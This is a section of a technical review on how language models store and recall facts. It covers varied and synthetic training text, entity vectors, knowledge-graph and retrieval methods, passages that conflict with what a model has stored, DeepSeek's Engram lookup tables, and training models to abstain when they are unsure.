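Referencing text is unusual, and simpler variation in the training text can also make facts easier for a model to use. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gave the person's birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

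| Biographies in the training text | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One per person, always in the same order | 9.7% |
| Five per person, in different words but the same order | 41% |
| Five per person, in the same words but different orders | 70% |
| Five per person, in different words and orders | 96.6% |

When the training text contained only one biography per person, the models could reproduce it almost perfectly but could rarely answer questions about it. Most of the questions they answered correctly were about birth dates, which always came right after the name. A model with 682 million parameters, trained on each biography 1,350 times, did no better.

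To explain this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict a person's employer from the model's hidden state at different points in the biography. With one biography per person, the classifier was right only about 2 percent of the time until just before the employer's name, when it became almost perfect. The model had apparently learned that someone born on 2 October 1996 who studied communications at MIT works for Meta, instead of linking the job to the person's name. With five varied biographies, the classifier was nearly perfect from the person's name onward. Changing the sentence order had made the name a more reliable cue than the earlier sentences.

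This problem differs from the usual complaint about co-occurrence. The person and the employer always appeared in the same biography, but the model associated the employer with the wrong part of it. Varying the biographies helped by making the person's name the best available cue for the employer.

Varied biographies of some people can also improve a model's accuracy on others. When the team added varied biographies of another 100,000 people, accuracy on people with only one biography rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect. When training included questions about half of the people from the start, accuracy on the other half was 86.6 percent, even though each person had only one biography. Even with varied biographies, a BERT-like model still failed on most facts longer than one word, because it learned to predict a hidden word from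 its neighbors, such as "Bellevue" from "WA", instead of from the person's name.

### Learning a fact or learning how to retrieve it

The improvement for people with only one biography suggests that models can learn a general way of retrieving facts. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, tested this by separating learning facts from learning to retrieve them. They first trained one model on invented capitals in five forms, including questions and commands, and another on the same capitals as plain statements only. They then trained both models identically on new capitals, all as plain statements.

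Both models could complete "The capital of X is" correctly for almost every new capital. But on the prompt "- Capital of X:", which neither had seen in training, the first model was right 97.7 percent of the time and the second 0 percent. Both had the same training on the new facts, so the second model's failure doesn't show that it had learned them badly. Replacing its hidden state just before the answer with the one from a successful prompt raised its accuracy from 0 to 96.3 percent.

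Practice on false facts also improved accuracy. Across two unfamiliar forms, accuracy averaged 1.2 percent after practice on plain statements alone, 68.1 percent after practice on incorrect capitals and 94.4 percent after practice on currencies. The kind of variation mattered more than whether the facts were true. When 5 percent of the facts appeared in other forms, such as questions, accuracy on the remaining facts with the unfamiliar prompt was 38.1 percent, compared with 0.3 percent when they appeared as reworded statements.

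This is a rival explanation for part of what Zhang and colleagues found, because their Referencing text contained questions and their Narrative text didn't. It doesn't easily explain why the model trained on Narrative text answered simple questions perfectly. Jang and colleagues also tested only new ways of asking for the same fact, not negation or two-step questions. Practice didn't transfer to every form, and accuracy reached only 16.5 percent for "X's capital is". Their detailed tests used a model with 410 million parameters, and they note that model size, pretraining and instruction tuning may change how strongly such practice affects retrieval.

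*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, could use the facts they were trained on. One invented fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. A model that has learned this should conclude that a Zorvathine container can't hold liquid nitrogen. Each answer received two scores, one for stating the fact and one for reaching the right conclusion. When training repeated the fact in two fixed formats, the first score was 26 to 28 points higher than the second. With 24 varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points.

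Some of those examples described consequences of the fact, so they might have revealed the kind of conclusion the test required. But the gap still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points when the researchers used only varied questions that asked for the fact itself.

Varied training text also helped the model retain older facts. After learning 20 facts one after another, the 4-billion-parameter model correctly answered 46 percent of questions about the earlier ones if all the training had been varied, and 1 percent if it had been repetitive. In a further experiment, retention depended on whether the later training was varied. How the model had first learned a fact had no clear effect on whether it could still use that fact after learning ten others.

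### Rewriting a small collection of documents

A language model can write five versions of every fact, which real documents don't provide. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) started with 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, has GPT-4 Turbo list the important people, places and concepts in a document, then describe how pairs and groups of three are related according to that document. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times the original number.

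Llama 3 8B correctly answered 39.5 percent of multiple-choice questions about the documents before further training and 56.2 percent after training on the new text from EntiGraph. Training on the original documents slightly lowered its score. Simple paraphrases helped much less than EntiGraph as the amount of text grew. GPT-4 scored 51.3 percent without access to the documents, so its existing knowledge of them doesn't fully account for the smaller model's result.

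Looking up passages when the question was asked still worked better, and the original Llama model scored 60.4 percent this way. EntiGraph training and lookup together scored 62.6 percent.

It may seem odd that a model learns more from text that adds no information. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which documents state links between things and training memorizes only the links that the text states. If a book links A with B and B with C, rewriting can add a sentence that links A with C. After $t$ rounds of rewriting, the share of all possible links that the trained model knows is roughly

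$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share of links that the documents state and $C$ limits how much rewriting can add. Rewriting adds some links faster than others, and $\mu(k)$ is the share it adds at rate $a_k$. As $t$ grows, the sum shrinks to zero and accuracy levels off at $p + C$. Rewriting therefore cannot supply a fact that doesn't follow from the documents. If they don't mention where someone was born, the trained model still has to guess, perhaps from the person's name.

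### Rewriting Wikipedia and pretraining text

Developers already rewrite training text on a large scale. *WRAP++* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Nemotron-CC project generated about 2 trillion tokens from web text, and that synthetic text made up 40 percent of the pretraining data for Microsoft's Phi-4. Rewriting methods differ in how much they help models recall facts.

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model propose strategies for studying each document, such as putting events on a timeline or linking a new fact to a familiar one, and then write text using those strategies. They compared this with simpler approaches by training Llama 3.1 8B on the Wikipedia pages behind 3,449 SimpleQA questions. Each rewriting method produced about 4 billion words.

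| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.4% |
| Original pages, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading, without knowledge of the test | 63.3% |
| Active Reading, aimed at the test | 66.3% |

The best score was about the same as the original model's score when it was given the right page (65.9 percent). The methods covered a similar share of the answers, so missing facts don't explain the differences. Lin and colleagues think Active Reading works better because its text is more varied. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) also attributes the diminishing returns from more rewritten text to a lack of variety, and tries to counter them by having the rewriter focus on a different question each time.

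These gains were much harder to get with more documents. When the team added other Wikipedia pages to the training text, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially, although the collection still covered less than 2 percent of Wikipedia. A higher learning rate and a larger share of ordinary text restored the accuracy. The team then rewrote all 6 million articles into 1 trillion tokens of text and used it to train a model called WikiExpert. WikiExpert scored 23.5 percent on the full SimpleQA test, compared with 7.3 percent for the original Llama 8B and 17.1 percent for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. Its training took 8 trillion tokens, half of them ordinary text, compared with the 15 trillion that Yang and colleagues cite for the leading open models of 2024.

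Even after training on varied text, models can give relevant but false answers. When asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, one of the less accurate versions in these experiments answered "geoffrey hinton". Hinton won the award in a different year, which the same training document mentioned. Rewriting that document many times strengthens the link between the award and all its winners, but the model also has to learn which winner goes with which year.

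Zhou and colleagues tried to add such distinctions by generating questions that require facts from two linked Wikipedia pages. Their method expanded about 8.4 billion tokens of Wikipedia into about 80 billion. It raised the share of SimpleQA questions that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 answered correctly at least once in 128 attempts from 34.8 to 49.1 percent. The best method that rewrites single pages reached 43.7 percent. Much of this 5.4-point lead came from the larger amount of text, and it shrank to 2.5 points when each method had about 8 billion tokens.

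In one comparison, placing two related pages next to each other without generating questions scored only 35.4 percent, so more co-occurrence between related names helped little by itself. But one success in 128 attempts shows only that the model can produce the correct answer, and it may still usually give a false one.

### Invented details and missing tests

A rewriter can add false statements to the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li had an early Llama model write biographies of invented people from six facts about each. The facts about Nicole Kevin Pratt included a management degree and a job at Procter & Gamble, and the model added a promotion to vice president in 2019, a husband and three children. For another person, it added an internship with Senator Chuck Schumer. These details are all plausible, but none was in the facts provided. In text about real people, many such details would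 be relevant but false, and a model trained on that text would learn the false details directly.

The risk grows when the rewriter has to connect unrelated things. When Zhou and colleagues paired Wikipedia pages at random, the rewriter made up relationships between them, and the score fell from 45.1 to 43.5 percent. This small drop suggests that the score is not very sensitive to false statements in the training data.

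Yu and Xiong (2026) address the problem in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* by training the rewriter itself. They give it one reward for staying faithful to the source and another for including something the model being trained has not yet learned. When the rewriter changes the format, such as by turning a page into questions, a small model judges faithfulness. That model was right on 95 percent of test examples, so some unfaithful text probably gets through.

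A program writes referencing text by filling in fixed templates, which avoids most invented details, but someone must first extract the facts as triples. Zhang and colleagues did not try to convert ordinary text into this form, and they note that doing so may require complex rewriting by a language model.

Most of this evidence comes from models that were already pretrained. They had learned language and many relations before being trained on the new facts, so the results may not carry over to training from scratch. Allen-Zhu and Li did train from scratch, but on artificial biographies with a few fixed relations. Yu and Xiong used ordinary web text and models with up to 2 billion parameters. In their tests, rewriting the text was equivalent to 3.4 to 5.2 times as much unique text as repeating the originals, but the tests covered common sense, language and science questions, not recall of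 rare facts.

The large rewriting studies also mainly report accuracy, so their gains could come from better associations as well as better knowledge of the facts.

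## Remedies in the architecture and the training objective

Rewritten text gives a model more chances to learn a fact, but the model still processes a name as a string of word pieces and has to store the fact in its weights. Some researchers have changed the architecture by giving the model vectors for people and things, a database or search results. Others have changed the training objective to reward the model for abstaining when it lacks the answer. Each change should weaken particular surface heuristics, although few tests check this directly.

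### Vectors for people and things

E-BERT, the remedy that Poerner and colleagues proposed for name cues, gives BERT a vector for the person or thing itself. They used Wikipedia2Vec, a program that learns vectors for both words and Wikipedia pages. To convert these into vectors that BERT can use, they fitted a matrix $W$ on the words that both systems share:

$$\min_W \sum_x \left\lVert W\,v_{\text{Wiki}}(x) - v_{\text{BERT}}(x) \right\rVert^2$$

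They then applied $W$ to the vectors of 2.7 million pages, without further training of BERT. ERNIE and KnowBert also use vectors for people and things, but they add new layers and more pretraining. The table gives P@1 in percent for models the size of the smaller BERT.

| Model | LAMA | LAMA-UHN (no helpful names) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 29.2 | 20.2 |
| E-BERT, vector in place of the name | 29.1 | 28.2 |
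| E-BERT, vector beside the name | 36.2 | 31.1 |
| ERNIE | 30.4 | 24.7 |
| KnowBert | 31.7 | 24.6 |

When the vector replaced the name, E-BERT correctly predicted French for all five actors in the earlier example. When the input included both the name and the vector, the model again predicted Spanish for Sylvia Lopez. Replacing the name with the vector therefore removes the name cue, while keeping both only weakens it.

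Entity vectors don't stop a model from relying on co-occurrence. Wikipedia2Vec learns a page's vector partly by predicting words from it and partly from the links between pages, so an actor's vector may be close to "French" just because the two often appear together. The LAMA benchmark can't detect this, since Dufter and colleagues matched BERT's score on it by picking the answer whose vector was nearest to the subject's.

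### Predicting the thing as well as the word

Rosset, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-Aware Language Model Pretraining*, changed the training objective as well as the input. Their model, KALM, is a version of GPT-2 whose training text comes with labels for 1.4 million people, places and other things. The model receives a vector for each label along with the words, and during training it has to predict the next label as well as the next word:

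$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \alpha \sum_i \max\left(0,\; s(h_i, e^-) - s(h_i, e_i) + \lambda\right)$$

Here $s$ measures the similarity between the hidden state $h_i$ and a label's vector. The second term is zero only when the correct label $e_i$ scores higher than an incorrect label $e^-$ by at least the margin $\lambda$. Half of the incorrect labels come from the correct label's 100 nearest neighbors in a knowledge graph embedding space. The model is therefore trained to reject close alternatives, which it must do to avoid relevant but false completions.

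KALM scored 28.1 percent on LAMA's T-REx questions, compared with 20.3 percent for a GPT-2 with the same layers and 25.1 percent for one with almost five times as many parameters in its layers. On TriviaQA, KALM scored 11.7 percent, the smaller GPT-2 7.3 percent and the larger one 17.8 percent. The new objective contributed to KALM's gains over the smaller GPT-2. In the small version of KALM, adding labels to the input alone raised the TriviaQA score from 3.4 to 4.5 percent, and also training the model to predict them raised it to 5.9 percent.

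The vectors for the labels add 420 million parameters and more than double the model's total size, so the comparison is less even than it looks. Rosset and colleagues leave these parameters out of the count because looking up the vectors takes little computation. The results also don't show which heuristic the training weakened. On Google-RE, which tests knowledge of where and when people were born or died, the score rose only from 4.9 to 5.4 percent, and in the small version it fell.

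The labels may even strengthen one shortcut. A dictionary assigns each name to the most popular entity with that name, so an obscure person who shares a name with a celebrity gets the celebrity's vector. Rosset and colleagues rely on the model to correct such mistakes using the surrounding text.

### Reading stored triples

A model that reads facts from a database doesn't have to recall them from its weights. *Barack's Wife Hillary* (Logan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes a model, AWD-LSTM, whose training text included a sentence about Super Mario Land, a Nintendo game for the Game Boy. Given the start of that sentence, the model still ranked "PlayStation" above "Game Boy".

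Their own model, the knowledge graph language model (KGLM), can look up triples from Wikidata as it writes. Before each word, it takes these steps:

1. It decides whether the word will refer to something, and whether that thing is related to one that the text has already mentioned.
2. If so, it chooses the subject and the relation, such as Super Mario Land and "publisher".
3. It takes the object, Nintendo, from the matching triple.
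4. It chooses the word, which it can copy from the object's name.

This should block the co-occurrence heuristic, because the object depends on the stated relation rather than on which name appears most often with the subject. The team tested it by having models complete sentences about six relations. The table shows how often the first word was right.

| Relation | GPT-2 (small) | KGLM |
|---|---|---|
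| Birthplace | 14% | 94% |
| Birth date | 8% | 65% |
| Author of a book | 0% | 61% |
| Spouse | 2% | 2% |
| Capital of a country | 6% | 0% |
| State that a city is in | 62% | 9% |
| Average | 15.3% | 38.5% |

KGLM trained on only 600 documents and GPT-2 on over 8 million. But for these scores, the researchers told KGLM which person or thing each sentence was about. When a program had to work this out, KGLM's average fell to 29.3 percent.

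A knowledge graph can supply the right object only after the model has identified which relation the sentence states, and KGLM's mistakes show that heuristics can return at this step. It completed "St. Louis is a city in the state of" with "Oldham", and Logan and colleagues attribute its poor results on this relation to selecting the wrong one from the graph. It completed "Paris Hilton was born in" with "1981", which is true but gives her birth year instead of her birthplace.

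Editing the database gave clearer evidence that the model used it. When the team changed Barack Obama's birth date to 21 March 2013, the model's top predictions changed from "August", "4" and "1961" to "March", "21" and "2013".

Liu, Yogatama and Blunsom (2022), in *Relational Memory Augmented Language Models*, used a looser design. A program extracts triples from the training text and fetches up to several hundred that involve the most distinctive names in the passage so far. The model combines them into one vector $m_t$ and mixes it with its own hidden state $h_t$:

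$$z_t = g_t \odot h_t + (1 - g_t) \odot m_t$$

The gate $g_t$ contains numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much each source contributes. The triples lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 19.0 to 18.5 on Wikipedia articles. But when the researchers deleted the relation from every triple, leaving only the two names, perplexity rose only to 18.7. More than half of the benefit therefore came from knowing which names belong together, which is a form of co-occurrence information.

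The relation may still matter when the model states a fact. When the researchers replaced Hawaii with Kenya or Paris in the triple (Obama, born in, Hawaii), the model completed "Obama was born in" with the new place. The memory also held other triples about Obama, so the model had to find the right one, but this evidence comes from a single prompt.

### How retrieval works

Current assistants more often read ordinary text than triples. Retrieval-augmented generation takes four steps:

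1. The system turns the user's question into a search query.
2. A retriever scores the stored passages. A keyword method such as BM25 looks for shared words and gives rare words more weight. A dense retriever turns the query and each passage into vectors and compares them.
3. The system puts the highest-scoring passages into the prompt.
4. The language model writes an answer, using the passages and whatever it has stored.

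Suppose the passages contain the answer with probability $r$. If the model answers correctly with probability $a$ when they do and $b$ when they don't, then

$$P(\text{correct}) = ra + (1-r)b$$

If the model alone is right 15 percent of the time about an obscure subject, retrieval with the invented values $r = 0.6$, $a = 0.85$ and $b = 0.1$ raises its accuracy to 55 percent. For a famous subject on which the model alone is right 90 percent of the time, retrieval raises accuracy to only about 93 percent, even with $r = 0.9$, $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.7$.

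Mallen and colleagues found that retrieval helped most on PopQA questions about unpopular subjects, where small models with retrieval outperformed far larger models without it. Lin and colleagues found that giving Llama 3.1 8B a page containing the answer greatly improved its results on SimpleQA, but the model still failed on a third of the questions.

### Surface cues in the search

Retrievers also rely on surface heuristics. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that dense retrievers favor short passages, passages with the relevant text near the beginning, and passages that repeat the query's exact words. These biases can lead a retriever to rank a passage that lacks the answer above one that contains it.

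According to *RPDR* (2026), a dense retriever that has rarely encountered a person's full name may mainly match a common part of it, such as "John". *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites tests on simple questions made from Wikidata triples, in which dense retrievers did far worse than BM25 and worked well mainly for common subjects. In the formula above, $r$ is therefore lowest for the subjects that need retrieval most. Adding a keyword search can help because it gives a rare surname more weight than "John".

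### Relevant passages without the answer

A passage can be about the right topic and still not contain the answer. For a question about Canada's capital, a page on the country's largest cities might mention Toronto many times and never mention the capital. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu et al., 2025) measured how strongly such passages mislead a model. Models fine-tuned on especially distracting passages were up to 7.5 percent more accurate than models fine-tuned on ordinary retrieval data.

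*Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) found that more advanced retrieval systems bring in more distracting passages. This makes sense because a system better at finding text similar to the question also finds more passages that resemble the question but don't answer it.

In *Sufficient Context* (2024), every model tested gave many wrong answers when the passages didn't contain enough information, although it could have declined to answer. Claude declined more often than Gemini and GPT but answered fewer questions correctly. Distracting passages resemble the misprimes that led BERT to answer "Kiev", and Gemini-2.5-Pro's trouble with misleading documents shows that reasoning models can have the same weakness.

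### Passages that contradict the model's memory

Studies disagree widely about how often a model follows a passage that contradicts what it has learned. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several of them. In a 2021 study that swapped one name for another in a passage, models kept their original answer 47 percent of the time. In a 2024 study with fluent passages written to support the false answer, models followed the passage 96 percent of the time. The 2026 paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence, since a passage with a swapped name may no longer make sense as a whole.

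A model should follow the passage when its memory is out of date, but not when the passage is wrong. The same paper cites a 2025 study in which GPT-5.2 correctly answered 89.2 percent of questions that called for its own knowledge, but only 33.7 percent when the prompt included plausible information that contradicted that knowledge. Retrieving a wrong passage can therefore lead a model to give a relevant but false answer even when it has stored the correct fact.

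A retrieved passage can also fail to replace an outdated fact stored in the model. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that passages influenced models least on facts that change over time or that people dispute. Whether a fact was changeable or disputed predicted a passage's influence better than the subject's popularity did. Models especially need recent passages for facts that change, such as who holds an office.

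Adjusting one part of the network is unlikely to fix this. Some attention heads promote the answer in the passage and others promote the stored answer, but *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites findings that heads can switch roles when the conflict between the two answers changes slightly.

### Training a model to look facts up

A model that uses ordinary retrieval has still memorized facts and associations that can compete with the retrieved passage. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) tried to keep specific facts out of the weights from the start. From a sentence about Napoleon, for example, the model should learn that people have a date and place of birth, but it should look up Napoleon's.

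To build the training text, GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents, and the team used these examples to train a smaller model that marked the rest of Wikipedia. This produced a database of 54.6 million triples. Before each marked fact, the text contains a lookup request with the subject and relation, followed by the value from the database. The loss skips the returned value:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

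Here $m_t$ is 0 for the tokens of a returned value and 1 for all others. Training therefore rewards the model for writing the right lookup request and for using the returned value in the text that follows, but not for predicting the value itself. When the trained model writes a lookup request, a program searches the database and inserts the closest match.

The table compares 382-million-parameter models trained on the same Wikipedia text. FactScore is the percentage of statements in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. The T-REx columns show how often the right answer appeared among the first five words and how often the first token was right.

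| Model | FactScore | T-REx, first five words | T-REx, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 14.0 | 52.0 | 34.5 |
| Trained to look facts up | 31.9 | 58.1 | 34.6 |
| The same model without its database | 12.8 | 38.5 | – |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0 | 60.5 | 44.4 |

Lookup more than doubled the accuracy of this small model's biographies, making it nearly as accurate as Llama 2. It did not improve the model's score on the stricter T-REx measure, though three other models gained 4 to 5 points.

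Without its database, the model still completed 38.5 percent of the T-REx statements. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some facts remain in the weights, but the model could also have earned part of this score by using cues in names or guessing common answers. So the method discourages memorization but doesn't stop the model from guessing when it doesn't look something up.

The lookup can also be misled by surface similarity. It accepts a stored entry whose wording is similar enough to the request, so a request about an obscure person could return a fact about someone with a similar name. But the error is easy to trace because the request and the returned value are both visible, and correcting a database entry doesn't require retraining.

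Ordinary retrieval did better on T-REx with the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 (75.8 percent against 58.7) but worse on biographies (20.1 against 23.9). The comparison is uneven because the retrieval system's starting scores match those of OpenAI's original GPT-2, not the version that Zhao and colleagues trained on Wikipedia.

### A lookup table inside the network

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeepSeek's Engram, a different kind of memory inside the model. A transformer needs several layers to combine the tokens of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into a representation of one person. Engram replaces some of this work with lookups in a table that the model learns during training.

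At each position, a fixed formula turns the last two tokens, and separately the last three, into the numbers of several rows in the table. The model joins these rows into a vector $e_t$. Because the same words always lead to the same rows, a gate compares the result with the hidden state $h_t$, which contains information from the rest of the text:

$$\alpha_t = \sigma\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h_t) \cdot \text{norm}(W_K e_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

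The function $\sigma$ produces a number between 0 and 1, and the model adds $\alpha_t W_V e_t$ to its hidden state (after a small smoothing step). If the rows don't fit the context, for example because a name has two meanings, the gate can suppress them.

Engram's baseline was a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative MLP blocks and uses only a few for each token. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used the same number of parameters per token and were trained on the same text, but 5.7 billion of Engram's parameters were in its table. A larger version of Engram had 18.5 billion parameters in its table.

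| Test | Mixture of experts | Engram, same size | Engram, larger table |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts by popularity) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |

Compared with a model of equal size, Engram's table hardly improved factual recall on PopQA but improved reasoning much more. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the table frees layers for other work. The representations in Engram's fifth layer were most similar to those in about the twelfth layer of the comparison model.

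When the team switched the table off, the model kept 29 to 44 percent of its scores on factual tests, but 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension. They conclude that the table is the main store of the model's facts. Another explanation is that the model uses the table to recognize names. Without it, the model might fail to identify the subject and therefore fail to retrieve a fact stored elsewhere. The gate opens most at the end of names and set phrases such as "Alexander the Great", which also fits this explanation. The model had also never trained without the table, so switching it off may have caused other disruption.

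Engram's design gives little reason to expect it to block surface heuristics, because two or three tokens are usually too few to contain both a full subject and a relation. In "The capital of Canada is", the last three words, "of Canada is", fit Toronto as well as Ottawa. The rest of the network still has to detect that the prompt is about the capital.

Developers have nevertheless adopted the idea. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters in Engram tables and 552 billion in the rest of the network. Its base version has about as much world knowledge as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with a third of the parameters. But DeepSeek also changed the training data and much of the architecture, so this comparison doesn't show what the tables contributed. According to *NGM* (2026), Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses a similar table and gate.

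### Rewarding "I don't know"

Another approach accepts that a model lacks some facts and trains it to decline when it would probably be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes the usual reward: a positive one for a correct answer, nothing for declining and a penalty $\lambda$ for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point and the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering is worthwhile when

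$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer, earns 0 for abstaining, and loses points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1 point, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being correct is above 50 percent. A penalty of 3 points raises that threshold to 75 percent. Such penalties remove the incentive to guess that ordinary accuracy scores create. TruthRL, a 2025 method, uses a penalty of 1.

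*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) measured the effect of rewarding models for declining to answer multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of 0.3, wrong answers from Qwen-3-4B fell from 32.5 to 10.3 percent, but the model declined 41 percent of the questions. That leaves about 49 percent answered correctly, down from at most 67.5 percent, so the model may have lost nearly as many correct answers as wrong ones.

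A smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, was worse at choosing which questions to decline. At one reward for declining, it answered everything and was right 49.1 percent of the time. A slightly higher reward made it decline 7 percent of questions, which removed 4.4 points of wrong answers and 2.7 points of correct ones. Declining the same share at random would have removed about 3.6 and 3.4 points, respectively. With a reward of 0.3, it declined every question. Once declining earns more than answering does on average, this is the best policy for a model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

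The same training had little effect on open-ended questions, because the models said "I don't know" too rarely at first. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model sometimes gives.

Developers also have trouble setting how often a model declines. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) trained separate models with TruthRL, using rewards for declining from −1 to 0. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an ideal model would answer whenever

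$$p > \frac{1 + r_{\text{decline}}}{2}$$

The required confidence would rise from 0 to 5, 12.5, 25 and 50 percent over the rewards tested. In practice, the models answered nearly every question at a reward of −1 and far fewer at −0.9, but higher rewards made little further difference. An ideal model would behave like this only if few of its answers had between a 5 and 50 percent chance of being right.

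Newer methods try to give developers finer control. For models that can search the web, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) gives a larger reward for declining a question when the model is less likely to get it right, and adds a penalty to discourage too many refusals. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* trains a model to follow different confidence targets and reports that this largely preserved its other abilities.

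### The heuristic behind a refusal

In the earlier example, a model with no stored fact about Canada's capital gives Toronto a probability of 62 percent. If the confidence threshold for answering is 75 percent, the model declines, and the user never sees the error. But it still ranks Toronto first, so it will answer "Toronto" if the user insists on a best guess or the developer lowers the threshold to 50 percent.

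A stronger association would still pass the higher threshold, as with the confident surname-based guesses of Wang and colleagues' small models. The threshold also keeps guesses that happen to be right, such as "French" for Jean Marais. The remaining answers are more accurate on average, but the model may have produced them the same way as before.

*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) explains mathematically why thresholds have limited power. It distinguishes between what a model can infer from general rules and facts that no rule determines, and proves lower bounds on how many falsehoods a model must accept to recognize a given share of the true facts. The bounds depend on how much factual information the model has memorized. No threshold can make up for missing facts, so a model with too little memory can accept fewer falsehoods only by rejecting more truths.
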